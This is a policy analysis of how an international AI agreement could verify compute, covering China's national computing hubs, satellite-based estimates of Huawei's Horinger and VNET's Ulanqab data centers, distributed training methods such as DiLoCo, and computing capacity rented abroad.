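Under its "East Data, West Computing" plan, China's government steers new data centers toward eight regions, called national computing hubs. Because it has announced these regions, analysts looking for large data centers can start there instead of searching the whole country. But a hub can be as large as a province, and companies also build outside the hubs, so analysts still have to find the individual sites.

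### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's big companies and internet users are in the east, while the north and west have more land, wind and sunshine. The national plan for computing hubs moves data across the country, as earlier projects moved water, gas and electricity. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces the plan to a March 2020 document from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency.

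The NDRC announced four hubs in the north and west in December 2021 and four more around the big cities two months later, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters*. China's State Council announced in February 2022 that the NDRC and three other central departments had also approved plans for ten clusters, smaller areas where companies are supposed to put their data centers.

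| Hub | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta (around Shanghai) | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |

When the plan began, the first four hubs were meant for work that can wait, such as storage, backup and offline analysis, and the others for services that need a quick response, such as telemedicine (China Daily, 2022). AI training fits the first group because no user is waiting for an answer.

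Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, shows why companies accept the remote locations. Electricity there costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and the average temperature is 4.3°C, which makes cooling cheaper. Beijing is only 350 km away, so a signal takes about 4 milliseconds to get there and back, according to Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*.

Central planners choose the regions and set targets, and the National Data Administration, founded in 2023, coordinates much of the work. Provincial officials lead the groups that oversee construction in several hubs. Telecom companies and private firms build most of the data centers. China Telecom and China Mobile were both expanding at Horinger in 2022, when work was expected to start on 14 projects there, according to China Daily's *Horinger New Area promotes data center projects* (2022).

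Companies did not always follow the plan, because many wanted their computers near their customers. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats* reports that Zhongwei's data centers were two-thirds idle in 2021. The AI boom has since made the north and west more attractive. More than half of China's planned data center projects are now there, according to research by the energy analysts BloombergNEF (BNEF) reported in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). But BNEF expects these regions to have only about a third of the country's operating capacity in 2030.

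### What the plan makes public

Local governments publish a good deal about their data centers, partly to attract investors. The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), a set of measures to support the industry, directs new data centers with at least 3,000 standard racks to the Horinger cluster "in principle". A company that builds elsewhere loses government support, but the measures do not forbid it from building.

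The same document defines the cluster as both Horinger New Area, near the regional capital Hohhot, and an industrial park more than 100 km away in Jining, a district of Ulanqab. An analyst who took the cluster's name literally and searched only around Horinger would miss the Ulanqab site.

The threshold of 3,000 racks is also imprecise because the power assigned to a standard rack varies. China's national statistics usually count 2.5 kW of capacity as one standard rack, which would make the threshold 7.5 MW. But a list of approved projects from the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) gives 3,000 standard racks a design power of 18 MW, or 6 kW each. A modern Nvidia rack would count as at least 40 standard racks by the national measure and at least 17 by Shanghai's.

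Shanghai's list is otherwise quite close to a site declaration, since it names each applicant and gives the address, number of racks and power. Horinger's planners approved a similarly detailed design for a data center of Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The site covers about 12 hectares and has four computer buildings, a 110-kilovolt substation and 100 MW of rack power, according to China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024).

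State-owned companies' equipment tenders can provide further clues, but none of these records reliably shows which chips a company installed, who rents them or what they compute. Published plans also tend to be much larger than what companies build in the first few years, as Huawei's Horinger site shows.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei held a groundbreaking ceremony for its Horinger data center on October 8, 2023. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported a plan for more than a million servers on 398 hectares. In 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated for Epoch AI that about 113,000 Huawei AI chips were running there (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

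Cottier and Bye bought sharp satellite images of the campus, which has three zones on land where villages used to stand. All three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, but the cooling equipment on the roofs differs. In the north zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, while the building next to it has no visible cooling equipment. Buildings in the south zone have many more cooling towers and chillers.

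The north zone's roofs had not changed for at least six months, so the zone was probably not just waiting for cooling towers to be delivered. Cottier and Bye left it out because they judged it unsuited to AI servers. For the other two zones, they also had Huawei documents describing servers designed mainly to train and run large AI models.

The analysts then judged which buildings were running, partly from the colored fringes, or "ghosts", around turning fans. The fringes appear because a satellite records different colors a fraction of a second apart, and the blades move in between. The table shows how Epoch AI combined the ghosts with other signs.

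| Date | Main evidence | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, with ghosts around its fans | 42 | 19,000 |
| March 5, 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1; a crane still over Building 4 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Ghosts and parked cars at Building 4 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Ghosts at Building 5 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 22, 2026 (forecast) | Local completion filing for Building 2 | 216 | 104,000 |
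| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 under construction | 351 | 141,000 |

Epoch AI based its forecast for Building 2 on a Chinese local government announcement that the building's "completion acceptance filing" was completed around September 23. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, and added three months for installing servers.

Counting the cooling equipment gave 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings, including Building 2. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across Horinger New Area, to get the 216 MW in the table. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW of that. But 76% is an average for the whole area, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. If all the racks in the three running buildings were in use, those buildings would have about 224 MW.

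Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips at Horinger from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has 76% of the computing capacity of an H100, and the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs at Horinger would be about 11% of all those sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites.

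Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site, but 18% of its IT power. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have 13% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which is still far behind.

The interval would be much less helpful for checking a declaration, because China could declare either 40,000 or 140,000 H100-equivalents without contradicting the study. The estimate also depends on the site using Huawei's own chips, which is a safe assumption for Huawei but less so for other Chinese companies.

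### Tracking Ulanqab

Ulanqab is a harder test because many companies are building there at once. The city had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). By late October 2026, companies had signed 109 projects in the city's high-tech zone, and 22 were under construction with nearly 30,000 workers, according to Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

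Alibaba says its modular design cuts construction time to 100 days, according to Yicai Global. A state that ordered sharp satellite images every six months could miss the whole construction of such a building.

The best-documented site there belongs to the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* follows it from land clearing in March 2024 to four operating buildings by December 2025, with 221 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 123,000 H100s, about 50% more than Horinger. ByteDance may own and use the chips, but Epoch AI labels both roles speculative.

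Epoch AI has weaker evidence for VNET's opening dates than for Horinger's. It assumed that each building opened three months after its structure was complete, and did not report seeing fans turning or water vapor. Its latest sharp image is from May 6, 2026, when Building 9 had all its chillers but only part of its roof. By December, the campus could easily have more than 221 MW running.

*Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, puts the opening of VNET's first phase earlier, in October 2024. But satellite images from February 2025 show five unfinished buildings at the campus Epoch AI tracks, none with a complete roof. The executive Xinhua quoted may have meant another VNET site in the city. A site declaration listing each building's coordinates would resolve this sort of confusion.

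The table separates what is operating at Ulanqab's three most prominent projects from what companies plan or journalists report.

| Project | Operating | Planned or reported |
|---|---|---|
| VNET | Four buildings, 221 MW of IT power | 700 MW of IT power by about September 2027 |
| Envision Galaxy Campus | Opened August 6, 2026; operating capacity not stated | 2 GW in total |
| DeepSeek | Nothing confirmed | About 1 GW, partly open in late 2027 or early 2028 |

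Headlines can blur the difference between planned and running capacity. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls the campus of Envision, a green energy company, the world's largest single AI computing facility. But the campus's 2 GW is a planned total, and the city's electricity use suggests that only a small part of it could have been running. Xinhua reports that computing in Ulanqab will use about 9 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, an average of about 1 GW for all the data centers in the city.

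DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, has not confirmed that it is building in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes the plan to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Other reports are less careful, with Caixin Global listing DeepSeek among companies that have already built computing infrastructure in the city and The Star describing it as building a data center of a gigawatt or more in the area.

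TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips to answer users' questions and has no current plan to train models on them. Epoch AI's forecast for Building 6 at Horinger, which is to use the same chip, implies that each chip provides about half an H100-equivalent and needs 1.8 kilowatts of IT power. At that rate, 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Horinger has now, and need about 280 MW. Even the full order would leave most of a 1 GW site without chips.

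### A city's total as a check

Ulanqab's published electricity use could also help test whether a list of its data centers was complete. Data centers usually draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so an average of 1,027 MW implies 1,280 to 1,710 MW of facility power. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives roughly 920 to 1,220 MW of IT power. If China declared only 500 MW of IT power in the city, a rival would have good reason to ask what was using the rest.

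The official count of racks supports this estimate. Zhang reports 720,000 racks built and 460,000 in operation. The racks in operation would have 1,150 MW of capacity at 2.5 kilowatts each, which is within the range calculated from electricity data, but 2,760 MW at Shanghai's 6 kilowatts, which is far above it. VNET's four buildings therefore account for about a fifth of the city's IT power, and analysts would have to find the rest at other sites.

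This check is imprecise because capacity grew during 2026, the rack count covers the high-tech zone while the electricity figure covers the city, and some of the electricity goes to ordinary computing. Both numbers also come from Chinese officials, who could adjust them to match a false declaration. Older published figures would be harder to change. For example, a rival could save Xinhua's figure of 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours for 2025 and compare it with a later declaration.

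Electricity use at individual sites may become harder to follow. Ulanqab plans to manage its industrial park's power supply as a single unit and distribute wind and solar power to the data centers inside. An analyst tracing power lines could then estimate the park's total but not each site's share. One company there, Centrin Data, already has its own 300 MW of wind and solar power and a dedicated 16 km line.

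Water use would be an even worse guide. Ulanqab's data companies used 1.54 million cubic meters of water in 2025, enough to remove about 120 MW of heat by evaporation, but their electricity use averaged about 490 MW. Part of the difference arises because VNET cools its computers with outside air for nearly ten months a year.

### Why the official capacity figures are hard to use

Chinese officials measure computing capacity in petaflops or exaflops. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand times more. To compare these figures with Western estimates, an analyst has to know which computers each includes and how many bits the calculations use for each number.

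China's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, a figure Hanso gives for 32-bit numbers. An H100 does about 989 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers but only 67 trillion with ordinary 32-bit ones. The target would equal about 300,000 H100s if it referred to 16-bit calculations, or 4.5 million if it referred to 32-bit ones.

The target also covered general computing and scientific supercomputers. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, says only 35% of it, or 105 exaflops, was for AI. Chinese officials reported a total of 246 exaflops for June 2024 and, a year later, 788 exaflops of 16-bit capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) uses the second figure for AI capacity. Much of the apparent tripling could come from the change in measurement.

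Even after conversion, the official and Western totals differ widely. The market research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025, which is about 1 million H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Tao also cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has roughly 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. That would be about 3 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's central estimate is similar, at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

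The gap may come partly from chips that officials did not count, and the Western estimates are also uncertain, so the gap is not evidence of hidden data centers.

Local totals can at least rule out some interpretations. Zhang reports 190,000 petaflops for Ulanqab but doesn't give the number of bits. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus there can do the equivalent of 243,000 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, so unless that estimate is too high, the city's figure cannot be for 8-bit numbers. If it is for 16-bit numbers, the city would have about 192,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two thirds of them at VNET. That share is surprisingly large for a campus with about a fifth of the city's IT power, though the other sites may have many ordinary servers or older chips.

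China also publishes a computing power index, but it is even less suitable for this purpose because a province could rise in it without adding any chips. The 2022 version, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, combines the amount of computing with scores for industry, technology, business environment and applications.

### Compared with the United States

American data centers usually leave a longer public record than Chinese ones. TechSpot reported that Epoch AI studied Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio using satellite images, land-use maps and gas turbine permits. Lawsuits, utility filings and local newspapers provide further information about American sites. Equivalent Chinese records are harder for foreigners to find, and Chinese officials can stop publishing them without much public challenge.

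But some Chinese records are very informative. The Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025) is an environmental approval for the power supply to a Volcano Engine data center in Shanxi province. The substation is entirely indoors, but the approval lists its three 150-megavolt-ampere transformers, one of which is a spare. The other two could supply nearly 300 MW. The approval also gives the lengths of both power lines (10.4 km and 35.3 km) and the number of towers on each.

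An analyst has to know that such a document exists, and the hub plan does little to help find this one because Shanxi is not in any of the eight hubs. Inside the hubs, analysts can at least monitor known industrial parks and the websites of the governments that run them. The United States has no national plan that narrows the search this way.

The two countries' published information may also be wrong in different ways. Local officials in China gain from announcing large projects, whether or not companies finish them. Some American developers hide a project's location to avoid local opposition. Analysts would often need satellite images to find out how much of an announced Chinese project has been built.

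### Would the hubs make a ready list?

China's government could probably assemble a list of large civilian data centers quickly. According to BNEF, large projects now need national approval before construction. An official plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, also calls for national and regional platforms to connect the public computing resources of leading companies by 2026, with a standard system of identifiers. Connecting the hubs requires officials to know what is there, although it is a separate aim from declaring them.

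A declaration limited to the hubs would leave out too much computing capacity. The government's target was for the hubs to receive 60% of new capacity, so 40% could go elsewhere even if the target was met. Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, about half of them operating and the rest only announced, with at least one in every region of mainland China except Tibet. Because they relied on public announcements, they would have missed any site that had not been announced.

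Some projects outside the hubs are large. Chinese companies planned 39 AI data centers, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. If the companies obtained all the chips, these sites would together have more computing capacity than Huawei's at Horinger.

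A hub can also use computers in another region. The Chongqing government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target of 100,000 petaflops of AI computing for 2027 and supports a computing base in Xinjiang to serve Chongqing. Some of the capacity in Chongqing's total may therefore be in Xinjiang, well over a thousand kilometers away. If both regions reported that capacity, an analyst adding up regional totals would count it twice.

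Epoch AI's search has a similar bias. Cottier and Bye looked broadly across the major hubs and found only two sites, VNET's campus and a Huawei site at Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is useful evidence about the hubs, but the search might not have covered a large site in a remote part of another province.

A declaration would work better with a nationwide size threshold, using the hubs only to decide where to look first. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, a site at Shanghai's 18 MW would have about 8,600 H100-equivalents, close to the size at which intelligence agencies could probably find it. A nationwide threshold would cover the projects in Shanxi and Xinjiang, but not Chinese companies' data centers abroad unless the agreement included them. Military data centers would also need an explicit rule, because China has no reason to put them in a civilian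 plan or publish their permits.

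## Training spread over many sites

A list of large data centers shows who could train the most powerful AI models only if that training needs large data centers. Developers could instead use distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model. If this worked as well as training on one campus, a company could divide a 1,000 MW project among ten 100 MW sites, and none of them would meet a threshold of 300 MW per site.

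### Why the chips are usually close together

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and some models have more than a trillion. Training is a long series of steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions, and make those changes. A model this large doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many chips, which need the fast links inside a data center to exchange data throughout every step.

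Developers usually split a training run between sites by giving each site a complete copy of the model, a method called data parallelism. Each site works on a different part of the batch and calculates its own changes to the model. The sites then exchange these changes and apply the average, so the copies stay identical. The sites communicate only once per step, but they have to send a number for every parameter.

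### How much data the sites exchange

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the sites send the change to each one as a 16-bit number. One exchange is then 16 terabits (trillion bits). If the sites exchange changes after every 10-second step, they need an average of 1.6 terabits per second. If they do so only every 500 steps, the average falls to 3.2 gigabits (billion bits) per second, less than a good business internet connection can carry. The last column shows the effect of compressing each number to 4 bits.

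| Exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate at 16 bits | Average rate at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 seconds | 1,600 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s |
| Every 24 steps | 4 minutes | 67 Gbit/s | 17 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 3.2 Gbit/s | 0.8 Gbit/s |

These averages are too low for a run in which the chips stop and wait for each exchange. To keep the delay to 5% of the computing time, the sites would need 20 times the average rate, or 32 terabits per second if they exchanged data at every step. They can avoid most of this increase by sending data while the chips keep working. In a common method that passes data around a ring, eight sites also need 1.75 times as much capacity per link as two.

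Distance between sites adds little delay. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber, a tiny part of a 10-second training step. Exchanging updates less often matters more because it changes the training itself. Between exchanges, each copy of the model learns from different text and drifts away from the others, so their average may be a worse model.

### From DiLoCo to a run across the United States

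In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then shares the change in its parameters. The method averages these changes and combines the result with the direction of earlier updates, which works much better than simply averaging the copies. The researchers found only a small loss of quality at 500 steps.

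The loss in quality depends on the model and the number of copies. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) includes a test of DiLoCo on a small language model, measured by perplexity (lower is better). With two groups of chips, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged data every step, 35.4 when they did so every 128 steps, and 36.4 every 512. With four groups, perplexity was slightly lower at 128 steps than at every step, but higher at 512.

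A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and exchanges them at different times, which avoids a burst of traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, so a broken machine at one site doesn't stop the rest. The researchers divided each model into 24 pieces and exchanged one piece per step.

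Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained with this method, using eight copies, scored about the same as ordinarily trained models on tests of language and image understanding. Compressing the updates to 4 bits raised a 2-billion-parameter model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Developers therefore cannot keep shrinking the traffic this way without losing quality.

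The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the announcement of the work, reports that the sites used connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s and finished training more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The paper itself calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because the team had not reserved the extra network capacity that a company would normally arrange for conventional training. The run is still good evidence that distant sites can train a model over modest connections. But the model was about one eightieth the size of the trillion-parameter example, so the run does not show how well the method works for the largest models.

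Companies have a reason to improve these methods even if they have nothing to hide, because breakdowns would be constant with 1.2 million chips. In a simulation of that many chips, the new method kept them doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed machines.

### A few giant campuses working together

The largest developers already train across several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published the distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Nvidia's test shows that the connection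 works, but not that a company would choose it for a full training run.

Google has also linked sites in Iowa and Nebraska. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, three of them are about 24 km apart and another is about 80 km away. It also reports that Google was upgrading them with high-capacity fiber. Under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, these sites would count as separate data centers even if they trained one model together. The Omaha site, with 237 MW of IT power, would fall below a 300 MW threshold.

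Microsoft plans a similar network over longer distances. It has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

The main reason to link campuses is electricity. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, which few places could supply. To find out whether a company could spread such a run across many sites, Epoch AI designed a 10 GW network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The sites would train a 72-trillion-parameter model and exchange updates after every step, so copies of the model would not drift apart and reduce its quality.

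Each training step would take about 5 seconds, and the designers allowed a quarter of a second of that to exchange data between sites. This would require 6,000 terabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic. Yet the 4,800 km of fiber and its equipment would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer than on one campus.

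This design is still hypothetical. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power. Long links can fail, and a network across many states needs more permits and more complicated software. A government could probably keep finding enough power for a single campus for longer than a company could. Berg and Ho (2025) judge in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the United States could power a single 7.4 GW cluster by the end of 2027 if the government made it a priority. A government that spread a training run of that size over many sites might therefore be trying to hide it rather than to get enough electricity.

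Every site in Epoch AI's design for linking giant campuses would use at least 300 MW and have cooling equipment that satellites could photograph. A rival would find the sites but could easily underestimate the largest possible training run if it treated each one as a separate machine.

### Many mid-sized sites, or thousands of small ones

A developer usually needs more computing to get the same result when a training run is spread over more sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one copy of the model to eight has the same effect as cutting training computing by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computing as a single campus. This is a rough extrapolation, and the results of Douillard and colleagues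 suggest that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

With a penalty of 1.5, a run that needed 1,000 MW on one campus would need 1,500 MW across eight sites, or about 190 MW each, which is below a 300 MW threshold. The sites would still be large enough to see from space, and many commercial data centers are about this size. No developer is known to have trained a leading model this way, but the 12-billion-parameter run makes it a realistic possibility for the next few years.

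Training on thousands of small computers is much further from the frontier. Several startups do this over the internet, using computers that belong to many owners.

Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on GPUs on different continents. The computers worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, followed in 2026.

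At the end of 2025, the largest training runs spread over many sites had used about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models, according to Epoch AI. Their computing had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. That doubt applies less to governments, which could buy the chips or order companies to provide them.

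A government that spread training over many sites would still lose efficiency. Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that large runs on many small sites are feasible but become more wasteful as sites are added. At Epoch AI's sixfold penalty, matching a campus with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take 3 million. That many missing chips would be easier to notice in sales records.

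| Arrangement | Best evidence so far | Cost in efficiency | Can outsiders see the sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few giant linked campuses | Leading developers already train across sites | Up to 5% more time in Epoch AI's design | Yes |
| Several mid-sized sites | A 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions | Perhaps 1.5 times the computing for eight sites | Usually |
| Thousands of small sites | A 72-billion-parameter model over the internet | Perhaps six times the computing for 10,000 sites | Mostly not |

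### Work that needs little communication

Some AI development, such as reinforcement learning, is much easier to spread over many sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing, and each site can do it alone. The site needs only an occasional copy of the latest model and sends back text.

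Sending a new copy of a trillion-parameter model to a site every hour would take an average of 4.4 Gbit/s. If the site wrote a million words or word fragments per second at 4 bytes each, the return traffic would be only 0.03 Gbit/s. Developers often let sites use a copy that is two to five updates old, so the sites can keep working while a new one arrives.

Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, combining attempts from more than 800 groups of computers. The computers producing attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, but they could not tell whether the distributed method was the cause.

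A developer could do the tightly connected part of training on one declared campus and much of the rest at smaller sites. As more work is done at smaller sites, a country's total computing capacity becomes more informative than the size of its largest site.

### Rules for linked sites

An agreement could apply its threshold to groups of sites as well as single ones, but deciding which sites form a group is difficult. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit of 25 Gbit/s between machines partly because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But Google's 12-billion-parameter run used 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so a rule based only on link speed could miss a similar run. A much lower limit would also cover ordinary business connections.

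The draft's separate test for chips that work together on the same tasks closes this gap in principle, but outsiders cannot see which tasks the chips share. A simpler rule would add up the power of all sites with the same operator or main user. If the total exceeded 300 MW, the government would have to declare every site above a lower limit, such as 10 MW. All eight sites in the 190 MW example would then be on the list, unless the government divided them among companies that appeared unrelated.

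Each site's entry could also list the other sites it is connected to by dedicated fiber, with the capacity of each link. A rival could then estimate the largest training run that the linked sites could support together. It could check some of these links against construction permits and company contracts, and it might see workers digging a new cable route. But the United States already has large amounts of unused fiber underground, and a company that leased some would leave little for a satellite to photograph.

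Lower size limits would bring more sites onto the list but make the list harder to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each could contribute to a large distributed run. At Abilene's ratio, 5,000 H100s would need about 4 MW, too little for analysts to reliably recognize the site from its cooling equipment. Rahman recommends thresholds for chip memory as well as computing speed, because memory limits the size of the model a small site can train. Checking either threshold would require chip records or inspections.

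The draft treaty would bar countries from spreading chips over so many sites that monitoring became infeasible, and its technical body could ask them to consolidate further. Countries also could not rotate small groups of chips among sites to avoid monitoring. These rules would make declared chips easier to monitor, but inspectors would still need another way to find undeclared ones.

Inspectors could also limit how much data enters and leaves a group of chips. In one version that Scher and Thiergart describe, 128 chips would have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside, fast enough to answer questions in text but too slow to exchange training updates. Chips producing attempts for reinforcement learning also send out little data, so the limit would have to slow incoming copies of the model too. A copy of a trillion-parameter model would take about 11 minutes to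 arrive at 25 Gbit/s, but 44 hours at 0.1 Gbit/s.

Such limits require access to the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about restricting networks in response to distributed training, and warns that if the methods keep scaling, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically. An early agreement could at least require governments to report when they begin a large training run across several sites, so that a rival would not have to infer it from the buildings.

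## Computing capacity rented in other countries

A company can train a model on chips in another country without shipping anything across a border, because its engineers can work over the internet. New START banned each side from permanently basing its long-range weapons abroad, so each side's national list could cover all of them. By contrast, a list of the data centers in China would leave out any computing capacity that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Malaysia's list would include the data centers that provide this capacity, but it might not show who was using them.

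### Four ways to use chips abroad

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, recognized that one data center can involve many companies. Different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, protect the computers from hackers, and use the computing capacity.

Companies use chips abroad in four main ways. In cloud rental, a customer pays for time on another company's chips. In colocation, the customer installs its own chips and rents space and power. A company can also set up a foreign subsidiary that buys chips in its own name, or have a developer build a campus mainly for its use. In the table's hypothetical example, a Chinese AI company uses chips in Malaysia, so Malaysia is the host state in every row.

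| Arrangement | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Operator | User | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | Cloud company or a landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company | Chinese company, working remotely | The site and its rough power, but no customers |
| Colocation | Landlord | Chinese company | Landlord runs the building, tenant runs the chips | Chinese company | The whole building, but not each tenant's share |
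| Foreign subsidiary | Subsidiary or a landlord | Subsidiary | Subsidiary | Chinese parent company | The site, and perhaps the subsidiary's name in company records |
| Dedicated campus | Usually a developer | Developer, cloud company or user | Varies | Chinese company | The whole campus, and often an announcement naming the user |

These arrangements can overlap. A subsidiary might install its chips in a landlord's building and sell computing time to its parent, for example.

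Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers but only about a fifth of computing capacity. Most colocation sites must be small. Dedicated campuses are larger and easier to attribute, partly because governments like to announce them. In May 2025, for example, President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

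### A site in Johor

DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, has an estimated 473 MW of IT power. DayOne is a Singapore company that began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data center firm.

Satellite images can show the halls, their stage of construction and the cooling equipment. If Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 applies, the site's true IT power is probably between about 340 and 660 MW, which is precise enough for a rough check. If Malaysia declared only 300 MW, the estimate would be 1.58 times the declared figure, and a rival using the 5% rule would ask Malaysia to explain the difference.

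The leases contain most of what a rival would want to know next, including who has chips in each hall, how much power each tenant has reserved and for how long. Epoch AI's summary of the five largest sites by power names an owner for every site except Nusajaya. An analyst who doesn't know the tenants would also struggle to guess which chips they use. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, 473 MW would support about 590,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 230,000 at the ratio for Huawei's site at Horinger.

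Outsiders usually learn a tenant's name from people or documents. The tenant may announce the deal, or a landlord that wants to sell shares may have to describe its largest customers to investors. Export records for the chips can be more useful because they exist whether or not the tenant wants publicity.

Those records became important in Malaysia in 2026. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licenses. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) stated that exporters needed a license if the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, even if the buyer was elsewhere. An exporter therefore has to find out who owns a Malaysian buyer.

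### Which state should declare the site

Under international law, a state can claim authority over activities on its territory and over its own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the host state, the operator's state and the users' state may all claim authority over the same data center. An agreement would need a rule for which state declares the data center.

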